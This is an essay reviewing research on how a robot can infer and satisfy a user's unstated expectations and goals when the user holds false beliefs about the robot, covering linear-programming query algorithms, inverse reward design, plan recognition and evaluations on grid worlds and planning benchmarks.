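Both limits are ordinary expectation elements. With a discount factor of 0.9, the starting state has a frequency of 0.1 and the end states have a combined frequency of 0.9, so an upper limit of 20% on the chance of ending in state a becomes the element ⟨{a}, ≤, 0.18⟩.

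Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards for setting out on each route, and let V(a), V(b) and V(c) be the discounted totals the robot earns by ending in each place. To satisfy the user in the user's model, the reward must favour route A:

r(A) + 0.1·V(a) + 0.2·V(b) + 0.7·V(c) > r(B) + 0.3·V(a) + 0.7·V(c)

To work in the robot's model, it must favour route B:

r(B) + 0.2·V(a) + 0.1·V(b) + 0.7·V(c) > r(A) + 0.3·V(b) + 0.7·V(c)

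Collecting the terms gives

r(A) − r(B) + 0.2·[V(b) − V(a)] > 0 in the user's model

r(A) − r(B) + 0.2·[V(b) − V(a)] < 0 in the robot's model

These two requirements are exact opposites, so no reward on states, or on actions taken in states, can satisfy both. A tie, where the expression is zero, doesn't help either. A user who for some reason expects only route A will be content, but route A is then also optimal in the robot's model, where it breaks the kitchen limit.

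In both models, switching from route B to route A lowers the robot's chance of getting stuck in the hall by 20 percentage points and raises its chance of getting stuck in the kitchen by the same amount. This change has the same effect on the reward in both models, but whether it stays within the user's limits depends on how often the robot got stuck in each place to begin with.

A reward can avoid this failure if it depends on the combination of route and result. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for getting stuck in the hall after taking route A or in the kitchen after taking route B. The user expects it to take route A, but the real robot takes route B, as it should. However, this reward function rewards the robot for getting stuck, and nobody would think of writing it without already knowing both the user's model of the robot and the accurate one.

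### Why percentage limits cause the clash

A reward assigns a fixed value to each visit to a state, while under a limit, visits are harmless up to a point and unacceptable beyond it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when a task involves several separate quantities, a single reward can rank policies correctly only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those quantities. One of their examples ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet. No single reward can reproduce this ranking if some policies meet at least one threshold that others miss.

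Their strict standard requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. They chose it because a robot often can't find the best policy in a complicated task, so the reward also needs to put the mediocre ones in the right order. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy takes a fixed action in each state, a suitable reward always exists. So a limit needn't cause trouble in a single model. In the charger example, a penalty for ending in the hall is enough to make route A optimal in the user's model. The trouble comes when the same reward also has to pick out the right policy in a second model.

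Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already proved a closely related theorem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their example, a robot starts at random in one of two places and has two actions. In one environment, the first action keeps the robot where it is and the second moves it to the other place. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. The robot's task is to take the first action in place 1 and the second in place 2. In the first environment, this policy brings the robot to place 1 and keeps it there, so the reward has to favour place 1. In the second environment, the same policy brings it to place 2 and keeps it there, so the reward has to favour place 2.

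This proof covers only rewards on states. Abel and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that similar cases exist for richer rewards. Their example doesn't show this, because a reward of 1 for each correct action works in both environments. In the switches example, by contrast, rewarding the actions failed and rewarding the place succeeded. A reward seems to carry over more easily when it attaches to what the user cares about, whether an action or a result, but in the charger example neither kind of reward is enough.

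Abel and colleagues also describe an efficient way to test whether one reward can serve several environments. The designer writes each environment's requirements as inequalities in the unknown rewards and passes them to a linear-programming solver, which finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The pair of inequalities in the charger example is a small instance of this. The method requires an accurate description of every environment, which a user who is wrong about the robot doesn't have.

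### What this means for inverse reward design

The theorem shows that no method based on a single reward can be guaranteed to work for every pair of models, but recovering a reward is still enough for many pairs. Sreedharan and Mechergui themselves mention the case where a reward leads to the same occupancy frequencies in both models. Recovering a reward is also enough for Alice's robot, because a reward that penalises lava suits both the map she imagined and the one with lava on it, even though the robot takes different routes across them. The earlier version of the expectation alignment paper therefore goes too far when it says that the theorem rules out methods like inverse reward design.

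Inverse reward design, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it up, can also handle the switches, provided the robot knows what the supervisor believes. With the charger, knowing the user's beliefs isn't enough. Suppose the user writes a penalty of 1 for ending in the hall and leaves everything else at zero. In the user's model, this makes the robot take route A, so the rewards that best explain the penalty are those that make route A better than route B. But any reward on states or actions that favours route A in the user's model also favours it in the robot's model, where taking that route would leave the robot stuck in the kitchen on 30% of nights. More evidence of the same kind would make the robot more confident in the wrong route.

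Even if a suitable reward exists, the robot may not be able to identify it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a reward learned from behaviour when actions have one set of effects, then used when they have another. For a wide class of assumptions about how people behave, the learned reward may lead to different optimal policies from the true one, even if the two sets of effects are almost the same. Inverse reward design partly allows for this by keeping a range of possible rewards and planning cautiously. That helps when the range includes the right reward, but the theorem covers cases where no right reward exists.

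### Expectations formed under false beliefs

An expectation-aligned robot aims at what the user expects now. When the user misjudges the robot, it isn't obvious that those expectations should be met, because they rest on false beliefs and the user might want something else after learning the truth. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists a different possible target for an AI system, *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would want it to do if they were rational and informed.

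In this framework, the user specifies outcomes rather than the route they imagine. The supervisor is wrong about which switch leads where, but expects only that the robot will end up safe. Correcting the mistake would change the reward the supervisor writes, but not the outcome the supervisor wants. Sreedharan and Mechergui therefore say that expectations carry over directly from the user's model to the robot's, while rewards may not.

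This seems right for the switches, but outcomes aren't always so easy to separate from the routes to them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant could serve her better by finding healthier ice cream than by cooking more vegetables. An expectation element can specify either vegetables on the plate or good health, but it doesn't show which one she wants for its own sake. If it specifies vegetables and she is wrong about what is healthy, a robot that meets it exactly will act on her mistake.

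False beliefs can also affect how much people ask for. The user with the noisy robot might have allowed it to get stuck on up to 20% of nights because nothing better seemed possible. If the robot could actually get stuck on only 5% of nights, an informed user would probably want that. But a policy that just meets the 20% limit would still count as aligned.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that preferences shift in this way. It reports that students' preferences about their education can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. It proposes that AI systems should not, on average, make the factual errors behind people's preferences worse over time. This is much less demanding than acting on what a fully informed user would want, which requires the robot to predict how the user's wishes would change after learning new facts.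 The user would also find that prediction hard to check. Telling the user about the mistake and asking again looks safer when there is time.

Even a well-informed wish can be bad. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be unethical as well as misinformed. Sreedharan and Mechergui aim only to make a robot do what its user expects, and treat whether the user's wishes fit society's values as a separate problem.

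The framework also leaves out slips in writing the reward. By its definitions, only a human-sufficient reward can be misspecified. A reward with a plus sign typed for a minus usually isn't human-sufficient, because a user who worked out its consequences would reject it, so the framework has no term for what is wrong with it.

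## Working out from a reward what the robot must reach and avoid

An expectation-aligned robot has to meet requirements that its user never wrote down. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for recovering them in the common case where the user wants the robot to reach some states and avoid others. The robot starts with the reward, its own model and the user's model, and assumes the user expects it to follow an optimal policy.

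To infer which states the robot must reach and which it must avoid, the algorithm works out where the reward would lead the robot the user has in mind. Looking for states with high and low rewards isn't enough, because users may reward means as well as ends, and they may leave out states that they think the robot is bound to reach or could never enter.

### Two lists of candidates

The user accepted the reward because every policy they thought it could produce was acceptable. So if one of those policies goes through the hall, the user can't have wanted the robot to avoid the hall, and if one skips the kitchen, the user can't have needed the robot to go there.

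The robot therefore makes two lists from the user's model. The must-avoid list contains states that no optimal policy visits, and the must-reach list contains states that every optimal policy visits. A state that only some optimal policies visit, such as a state in one of two equally short corridors, goes on neither list.

Both lists are usually too long, because the must-avoid list includes every state that is merely out of the way and the must-reach list includes every place the imagined robot has to pass through. But they include everything the user requires. The must-avoid list even covers the tabletop that the user never thought to forbid, because the user imagines a robot that can't jump and so never gets there. A policy that satisfies both lists in full must therefore satisfy the user, and the robot needs to ask questions only if it can't find such a policy.

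The robot builds the lists with *linear programs*, which maximise a weighted sum of unknown numbers while other weighted sums stay within limits. Standard software solves them reliably. Here the unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The basic program finds an optimal policy:

maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), over all states and actions

subject to Σ x(s, a) = δ(s) + γ·Σ x(s′, a′)·T(s′, a′, s), for every state s

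On the left of the constraint, the sum runs over the actions available in s. On the right, δ(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The constraint ensures that the robot visits a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. None of the x values can be negative. The highest total the program can reach, V\*, is the value of an optimal policy.

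To test whether a state belongs on the must-avoid list, the robot constrains the total reward to equal V\*, so that only optimal policies remain, and then maximizes the frequency of visits to that state. If the maximum is zero, no optimal policy visits the state, and it joins the list. To test whether a state belongs on the must-reach list, the robot keeps the same reward constraint and requires the number of visits to be zero. If the program then has no solution, every optimal policy visits the state.

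This takes up to two programs per state, so a grid with 121 cells can need 242 before the robot asks its first question.

### Looking for a policy that satisfies both lists

The robot now switches to its own model and looks for a policy that avoids everything on one list and reaches everything on the other. That may be impossible, so the program allows violations but counts them:

minimise Σ d(s), over all states on either list

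subject to x(s) − d(s) = 0, for every state on the must-avoid list

and x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε, for every state on the must-reach list

Here x(s) is the total weight of visits to s, and the constraint on arrivals is the same as before but uses the robot's own transition probabilities. Each d(s) is a *slack variable*, a nonnegative number that measures how badly the policy breaks one requirement. For a must-avoid state, it equals the weight of the unwanted visits. For a must-reach state, it is how far the weight of visits falls below a small threshold, ε. The paper prints zero instead of ε, and the difference matters.

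If every slack variable is zero, the robot has found a policy that satisfies both lists, and it can start work without asking anything. Otherwise, it asks the user about each state with positive slack: "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" If the user says yes, the requirement becomes a hard constraint; if not, the robot drops it. Then the robot solves the program again.

The process ends when the slack is zero or when the hard constraints alone can't be satisfied. In the second case, the robot reports that there is no solution, which is justified because the user has confirmed every requirement that prevents one. Each round of questions removes at least one state from the lists, so with finitely many states the process must end.

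The published pseudocode also reports "no solution" if the lists run out, even if the last answer made a policy possible. This never happens with a small threshold. Every policy visits the starting state, so that state is always on the must-reach list, never has any slack, and never comes up in a question.

### The hall and the rug

Suppose a robot can go from its starting point to a hall or onto a rug. The rug leads to the goal, and the hall is a dead end where the robot would stay for good. The user believes that the hall leads to the goal and the rug is the dead end. The user gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9.

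In the user's model, the only optimal policy goes through the hall to the goal. The must-reach list therefore contains the start, the hall and the goal, and the must-avoid list contains only the rug. The reward is the same whether the user doesn't mind the robot crossing the rug or wants it kept off because the rug has just been cleaned.

A robot that simply maximised the stated reward would cross the rug without asking. The algorithm compares the two routes in the robot's own model. Going into the hall gives the hall a weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 and the goal a weight of 0. Crossing the rug gives the rug a weight of 0.9 and the goal a weight of 8.1. With a threshold of 0.1, the slack is as follows.

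| Route in the robot's model | Rug (avoid) | Hall (reach) | Goal (reach) | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the hall | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Over the rug | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the robot must commit to one route, it picks the hall, because that has less slack, and asks, "do I need to visit the goal?" The question is odd because the goal is the only state the user rewarded. The program treats every must-reach state alike, and the penalty for missing one is at most 0.1, however much reward the user attached to it.

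The user says yes, which leaves only the rug route. The robot then asks whether it must avoid the rug and whether it must visit the hall. If the user says no to both, the robot crosses the rug and reaches the goal. If the user says yes to either, no route works and the robot reports that the task can't be done.

The robot needed three answers to choose between two routes. It would have needed only one, about the rug, if it had assumed that the rewarded state was the goal and the hall was just a way to get there.

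### What the printed program lets through

With zero in place of the threshold, the constraint on must-reach states becomes x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0, which always holds because neither number can be negative. In the example, the robot would go into the hall, find no slack anywhere and stay there. It would never ask about the goal or discover that it had failed to reach it. The paper also prints the hard constraint for confirmed goals with zero in place of the threshold, so even a goal the user had insisted on would have no effect.

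The researchers' code presumably differs from the printed program. In a grid where the robot can stay where it is, doing nothing would satisfy the printed constraints without any questions, but their experiments did produce questions.

A positive threshold fixes this, but the program can still satisfy the user's requirements only nominally. It can split a state's weight between several actions, which allows the robot to choose among them at random. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that the best policy under constraints can be random. The paper on expectation alignment defines a policy as one fixed action per state, but its linear programs don't enforce that.

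If the robot crosses the rug on one run in 81 and enters the hall on the rest, the goal gets a weight of 8.1/81, which is exactly the threshold of 0.1. The only slack left is 0.9/81, or about 0.011, for the rug. Either fixed route would leave far more slack, so the program selects this mixture, and the robot asks only about the rug.

Suppose the user says the rug is fine. Any mixture that crosses the rug on at least one run in 81 and enters the hall on at least one run in 90 now has no slack. The robot can stop asking questions and adopt the policy that leaves it stuck in the hall on 80 of 81 runs. This policy is formally expectation-aligned, because the user required only that the goal's occupancy frequency be above zero, and it is.

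The same thing can happen without random choices if the robot's actions sometimes fail. A route that reaches the goal once in a hundred attempts still counts as visiting it.

Requiring one action per state would rule out deliberate mixtures, but it means solving an integer program, which can take much longer. Using the stated reward to break ties among the policies with no slack would also help and would take less computation. In the example, the robot would then reach the goal on 89 runs out of 90 and visit the hall on the remaining one, just to satisfy a requirement the user may not have. If the user cares about reliability, the robot needs to know how often it must reach the goal, and neither of its two questions covers that.

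### When the user plans imperfectly

Both lists assume that the user expects an optimal policy. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan extend the method to noisy-rational users, who may have any reasonably good policy in mind. The robot sets a cutoff and treats every policy above it as plausible.

The robot doesn't know which plausible policy the user was imagining, so it can't rule out that the user wanted to avoid a state just because one of those policies visits it. The must-avoid list now holds every state that at least one plausible policy avoids, and the must-reach list holds every state that at least one visits.

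In the user's model of the hall and the rug, the hall route is worth 8.1 and the rug route is worth 0. If β is 1, the user expects the rug route with a probability of about 0.0003. Any sensible cutoff excludes it, and if the robot considers only fixed routes, the lists don't change. If β is 0.1, the probability is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e^0.81), or about 0.31, so a cutoff of 10% includes both routes.

| State | Hall route | Rug route | Must avoid? | Must reach? |
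|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | visits | visits | no | yes |
| Hall | visits | avoids | yes | yes |
| Rug | avoids | visits | yes | yes |
| Goal | visits | avoids | yes | yes |

Three of the four states are now on both lists. The robot has learned only that the user doesn't object to the starting point. No policy can both avoid a state and visit it, so each of the three has some slack whatever the robot does, and the robot has to ask about all of them. On a large grid with a generous cutoff, it would have to ask about nearly every cell.

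Randomized policies make this worse. A policy that takes the rug route once in a million runs is worth almost as much as the best one, so any cutoff below 8.1 puts the rug on the must-reach list. The test as printed adds every state to that list, even those the robot could never reach, because it only checks whether a certain program has a solution, and that program never requires a visit to the state.

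The cutoff also seems hard to choose. An 11 by 11 grid with four actions per cell has more than 10⁷² fixed policies, so even the best one may have a tiny probability. The extension's caution is justified because it avoids dropping any real requirement. But the extension treats a state the user almost certainly wants the robot to visit the same as one that appears in a single far-fetched policy. Keeping a probability for each requirement would preserve much more of the information in the reward.

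### Five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the basic method, which is meant for users who expect optimal policies, on five kinds of grid. In each, the simulated user wanted the robot to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states, but was slightly wrong about the layout. For example, one user didn't know about a movable walkway, and another thought the obstacles were in different places. The other grids had connected rooms, puddles of difficult terrain, or a maze. Each kind of grid came in four sizes, with five random versions per size.

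The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid. The highest average came from the 11 by 11 walkway grid. The number of questions varied a lot between versions of the same grid. On the 9 by 9 walkway, the mean was 4.5 and the standard deviation was 4.8. The average time ranged from about 3 to 225 seconds and was longest on a 12 by 12 grid of rooms.

The researchers compared the expectation alignment method with a simplified version of inverse reward design. The simplified version took less than a second, not counting the time to compute the two lists, and its policies broke about 1 to 6 expectations on average. The expectation alignment method broke none, which follows from its design if the answers are correct.

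This comparison is little evidence about inverse reward design itself, because the simplified version left out the posterior over possible rewards, which is central to the original method. It gave a high reward to every state on the must-reach list and a negative one to every state on the must-avoid list, then maximised the total. With rewards of 1 and −1, a robot using this version would get a total reward of 10 by staying in the hall and only 8.2 by crossing the rug to the goal, so it would stay in the hall. Both methods started from the same two lists and only one could ask questions, so the results mainly show how much the questions help.

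The robot also put its questions to a program that knew the correct expectations rather than to a person. This matters more than usual because the user has false beliefs. Someone who thinks the hall is the only way to the goal might well say yes when the robot asks if it needs to visit the hall. The robot would then record the hall as a requirement in its own right and report that the task is impossible, although the user would have been happy with the rug.

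### Choosing a question by its worst case

The second comparison was with *minimax-regret querying*, which solved none of the grids within the 30-minute limit. Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed it for a somewhat different situation in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). A user asks a robot to turn off a switch, and the robot doesn't know if it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the doors on the way. It does none of these without permission. It already has one safe route and may ask the user one question, about a limited number of things, to find a better route.

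Suppose the safe route takes 10 steps, a route over the carpet takes 4 and a route through a closed door takes 7. The robot may ask whether the carpet or the door is allowed, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and the door would have been fine. The robot then takes 10 steps when it could have taken 7, so its regret is 3. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits and the carpet would have been fine, which gives a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. The robot asks about the carpet because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

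The robot finds the routes worth comparing by working out the best policy for different combinations of permissions. It never needs to ask about anything that none of these policies would change, such as a box in a far corner. The number of combinations doubles with each additional relevant item, but the robot can skip many of them. In one example with four relevant items, it could rule out 11 of the 16 combinations without working out their best policies. In 1,500 trials on a 6 by 6 grid with ten carpets, this method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time.

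Mechergui and Sreedharan treated every feature of their grids as unknown, and the running time went to computing the exponentially many policies to compare. That is a weakness of the method, but the test also applied it outside its intended setting. Its designers later pointed out that it can't be used unless the robot already knows a safe policy.

The sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), deals with that case and would have been a better comparison. Its robot starts with no known safe policy and asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, the same two outcomes as in expectation alignment. The robot's linear program requires the goal to have at least a certain positive occupancy, set at 0.1 in the tests, and picks the policy with the highest reward among those that qualify.

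This robot also has an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each thing, which it uses to ask fewer questions. In an example adapted slightly from the paper, two routes lead to a switch. Both go through the same door, then each crosses a different carpet. The user will allow the door with probability 0.5 and each carpet with probability 0.6.

Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with a carpet on the route most likely to be safe. The user is more likely to say yes about a carpet, but a "no" about the door rules out both routes at once, whereas a "no" about a carpet rules out only one.

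In the general method, the robot looks for small sets of features that would block every route if they were all off limits. In this example, the door is one such set and the two carpets together are another. A safe route exists if the user allows at least one feature in every blocking set, and none exists if the user forbids something on every route. The robot asks about whichever feature it expects to bring it closest to either conclusion.

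The researchers ran 200 simulated trials for each of three grid set-ups, with 10, 12 and 14 carpets. Their rules for choosing questions needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question with 14 carpets. To run the rules on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, they gave the robot only 5 seconds to look for blocking sets and had it use the ones it found.

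In the example of the hall and the rug, this robot would take the goal as given. If it already knew that it was free to move around, it would need to ask only about the rug. A robot using expectation alignment asks more because it doesn't take the goal as given, but it has the advantage of learning from the user's model. If it can use a route that the user already expects it to take, it doesn't have to ask about the carpets on that route, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat a carpet as off limits until the user says otherwise. The two ideas seem compatible, since a robot could use the user's model to shorten the lists and then choose its questions by their likely answers.

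### Questions that people can answer

A program with a list of forbidden cells can easily answer "Do I need to avoid this cell?" A person would probably find it easier to talk about features, such as rugs in general or distance from a laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a forerunner of their knife-carrying robot that also looks for features a person may have neglected in demonstrations. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, and the user's silence about the rug is ambiguous in the same way.

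This robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations with it in mind, rather than showing pairs of routes to choose from. If the feature varies just as much in the new demonstrations, the person probably doesn't care about it. In a study with a physical Franka arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. Giving new demonstrations takes more effort than answering yes or no, but the person doesn't have to put a rule into words.

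People may also answer slowly or not at all. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have a robot choose which situations to ask about and what form the question should take. It weighs how much it would learn against the effort each form of feedback requires and the chance of getting a reply. They tested this only in simulation. The expectation alignment algorithm assumes that every question gets an answer and that all questions take the same effort, so a robot using it in a busy household could keep waiting for an answer about the rug long after the user expected it to reach the goal.

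## Working out a hidden goal from a plan the robot cannot follow

A user's description of the steps of a task gives the robot more information than a reward does, even if the robot can't carry out those steps. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan show how a robot can use such a plan when the user has stated only part of the goal, as in the story of the tea and the ladder.

### Between the stated goal and the imagined result

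The robot has its own model and the user's model. Both contain the same fluents, but they may differ in the initial state and in what the actions do. The robot also has the stated goal, Gᴴ, and a plan, πᴴ, that the user believes would work. It doesn't know the true goal, G\*. Every action is deterministic and has a cost of 1, so the cost of a plan is its length.

A stated goal Gᴴ is *misaligned* if some sequence of actions achieves it in the robot's model without achieving G\*, even if the robot would never choose that sequence. "Make tea" would be misaligned even in a kitchen where the good leaves were nearest, because the robot could still use the poor ones.

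The robot can't climb the ladder, but it can simulate the plan in the user's model and see how things end up. Call the final state Sᴴ. Suppose four facts hold there: the tea is made, the leaves are good, the robot used the ladder, and the ladder is next to the cupboard. If the plan would have given the user everything they wanted, every part of the true goal is somewhere among these facts:

Gᴴ ⊆ G\* ⊆ Sᴴ

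The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". At one extreme the user wants only the tea, and at the other they want all four facts. Three facts are undecided, so there are eight possible goals.

As with the requirements inferred from a reward, the robot needs to ask only if it can't satisfy all the possibilities at once. If it can reach a state that includes all of Sᴴ by any route, it can start right away. For example, a robot that could climb but had to unlock the ladder first would add that step to the plan and start.

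The user can also describe how they would make the tea themselves. The robot then simulates the plan in the user's model of their own abilities.

### When to stop asking

The robot first checks whether it can achieve the stated goal. If it can't, it reports that no plan exists. Otherwise, it tries to plan for all of Sᴴ. If that fails, it puts the undecided facts in a queue and asks about them one at a time.

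The robot stops and reports that no plan exists if it can't achieve the stated goal together with everything the user has insisted on. It also stops if it finds a single plan that achieves the stated goal, everything the user has insisted on and everything it hasn't asked about yet, and it carries out that plan. If the queue runs out, the robot knows the goal exactly and plans for it. The algorithm therefore always finds a solution if one exists and the user answers correctly.

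Suppose the tea robot can raise its arm to the top of the cupboard. It asks whether it has to use the ladder, and the user says no. It can achieve the other three facts together, so it stops asking before it finds out where the ladder should be. It therefore plans to carry the ladder to the cupboard, leave it there, raise its arm, take the good leaves and make the tea.

The algorithm asks fewer questions by having the robot do work that may be unwanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan report how many questions the robot asked and how long it took, but not how long its plans were, so it's hard to say how much needless work this adds.

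### Why some cases will always be slow

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Ordinary planning, where the robot knows the whole goal and has to find out whether any plan achieves it, was already known to be one of the hardest problems in the class.

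The proof turns any ordinary planning problem into a goal alignment problem. In the new problem, the user believes that the robot has a button that achieves the entire goal at once, and plans for it to be pressed. The robot has no such button. Even if it learns the goal by asking about every fact, it still has to find out whether the original planning problem has a solution. A fast method for every goal alignment problem would therefore also solve every planning problem quickly.

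All the difficulty in this proof comes from planning, so it doesn't show how hard it is to choose a few good questions, which is the new part of the problem. The algorithm repeatedly runs planning software, which in practice works well on many problems of moderate size.

### What the extra steps reveal

To decide what to ask about, the robot estimates how likely each undecided fact is to be part of the goal. In the user's model, the robot could make tea in one step from the nearest leaves, yet the user described five steps. The other four must have been for something, and a fact that accounts for all of them is a good candidate. The estimate for a fact f is

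p(f) ∝ exp(−β·[C(πᴴ) − C(f)])

Here C(πᴴ) is the length of the user's plan, and C(f) is the length of the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. This is noisy-rational choice again, with β measuring how reliably the user avoids wasted steps. The table uses β = 1 and assumes the ladder counts as used once the robot takes something down from it.

| Fact | Shortest plan that includes it | Steps | Gap | Score |
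|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaves are good | the user's whole plan | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot used the ladder | the user's whole plan | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is by the cupboard | fetch it, put it down, make tea from the nearest leaves | 3 | 2 | 0.14 |

The ladder's position rightly gets a low score, since nobody who wanted only that would have the robot climb up as well. But using the ladder gets as high a score as the good leaves, although hardly anyone wants a ladder used for its own sake. The score can't distinguish an end from a means that takes the whole plan to achieve, so the robot still has to ask.

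The score can also go wrong when the user wants two unrelated things. Suppose the plan has a sixth step, opening the window. The shortest plan with good leaves is now one step shorter than the user's plan, so good leaves score 0.37. The shortest plan with an open window is to open it and make tea from the nearest leaves. That plan is four steps shorter than the user's, so the open window scores 0.02. This is the lowest score of all, even though opening the window does nothing for the tea and the user must have had another reason to include it.

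The idea comes from *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010), whose method avoids this flaw by scoring complete goals instead of single facts. The goal of good tea with the window open takes six steps, so it explains the whole plan. However, someone has to list the candidate goals, and the number of possible goals doubles with each undecided fact.

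Their method also works when the observer sees only some of a person's actions. For each candidate goal, it compares the optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the optimal plan that doesn't. In six kinds of planning problem, with an optimal planner, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals at least 75% of the time when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and every time when it saw half or more. In these tests, the observer and the person it watched had the same model of the world. Goal alignment keeps that condition by calculating the scores in the user's model.

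A robot that watches people at work, instead of being given a plan, would have another limit. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that this kind of scoring can't deal with failures that can't be undone, because it assumes every goal is still within reach. If someone spills the last of the good leaves, no plan leads to good tea any more, so the robot can't score the goal the person had.

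### Which question to ask first

A good question tells the robot whether it can meet the true goal. The value of asking about f is

p(f)·V(yes) + (1 − p(f))·V(no)

where V(yes) and V(no) measure how certain the robot would be after each answer. Calculating them exactly means checking every possible goal, and one of the test problems has 69 undecided facts, or about 6 × 10²⁰ possible goals. Mechergui and Sreedharan use a cheaper estimate. It depends on the *blocked* facts, those in Sᴴ that keep the robot from achieving the whole state.

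If the robot can't achieve f at all, V(yes) is 1, because a yes proves that the task is impossible. Otherwise, V(yes) is the probability that the user wants every blocked fact, which is the product of the facts' separate probabilities. V(no) is the same product with f left out.

In the tea story, using the ladder is the only blocked fact. If the user says they want it used, the task is impossible. If they say they don't, no blocked facts are left, and a product of no numbers counts as 1. Asking about the ladder therefore has a value of 1 whatever the probabilities are. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants the ladder used, each of the other questions has a value of only 0.5. The robot should ask only about the ladder.

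But in the researchers' ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average, and as many as eight in one run. A possible reason is that the formula gives scores that are only proportional to probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain how to convert them. If the robot treats the ladder's score of 1 as a probability of 1, every question has a value of 1 and the robot can't use the formula to choose between them. A robot that asked about eight facts in random order would take 4.5 questions on average to reach the one about the ladder, which is close to the reported figure.

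The estimate also handles some combinations of facts badly. In a 2023 version of the paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that if the robot can achieve a fact in isolation, it can also achieve it alongside any others. This fails for a robot with one gripper, which can hold the red block or the blue block but not both. Such mistakes can put the questions in a poor order, but they don't lead to a wrong plan, because the robot always checks with the planner before it stops.

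### Twenty-five planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard problems from a planning competition, five from each of five domains. In Blocksworld a robot stacks blocks, in Driverlog and Logistics it delivers packages, in Elevators it moves passengers between floors, and in Rover it explores a planet. They treated each problem's original goal as the true goal and deleted one fact from it at random to make the stated goal. They made the user's model by randomly removing some preconditions and delete effects (effects that make a fact false) from the original model. They ran each problem ten times.

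| Domain | Problems with no questions | Average questions, out of the number of undecided facts, in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 2.6 of 3; 3.8 of 4; 5.9 of 7; 6.4 of 7; 7.3 of 8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 of 24; 14 of 25 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8 of 12; 10.3 of 12; 10.8 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could reach everything the user had imagined and asked no questions. That is a good result for a check that takes a single call to a planner. The slowest problem took about 35 seconds.

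The evidence that the robot chose its questions well is much weaker. It was compared only with a robot that asks about every undecided fact. A fairer comparison would be with a robot that asks in random order and stops under the same conditions. With one blocked fact among 55, that robot would need 28 questions on average, slightly fewer than the 29.3 the original robot needed in the hardest Rover problem. With several blocked facts it would need more, but the paper doesn't give the number of blocked facts.

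Some of the robot's questions in Blocksworld may come from how the researchers made the user's models. Suppose a user's model leaves out that a gripper stops being empty when it picks something up. That user imagines a final state in which the gripper is both empty and holding a block. This state is impossible, so the robot has to ask.

Removing preconditions and delete effects also makes every simulated user too optimistic about what the robot can do. The tests therefore leave out users who don't know about something the robot can do and so can be surprised by a shortcut. And since the robot should always have been able to meet the original goal, we learn little from the tests about how well it recognises an impossible one.

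### Giving the same puzzle to language models

A language model might be able to tell from general knowledge that people want good tea and don't care about ladders. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave several open models the user's plan, both descriptions of the problem and the part of the goal the robot knew, then asked for the whole goal. They generated 500 problems in five domains. In each problem, the user had two to four false beliefs about the starting state, and the user's plan worked only in the user's model.

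Qwen3.5-27B did best, naming the exact goal in 52% of the Rovers problems it completed, but in only 12% of the satellite-scheduling problems it completed. Gemma-4-26B got between 4% and 31%, depending on the domain. None of the models asked a question without being told to, though they were prompted for an answer and had little opportunity to ask.

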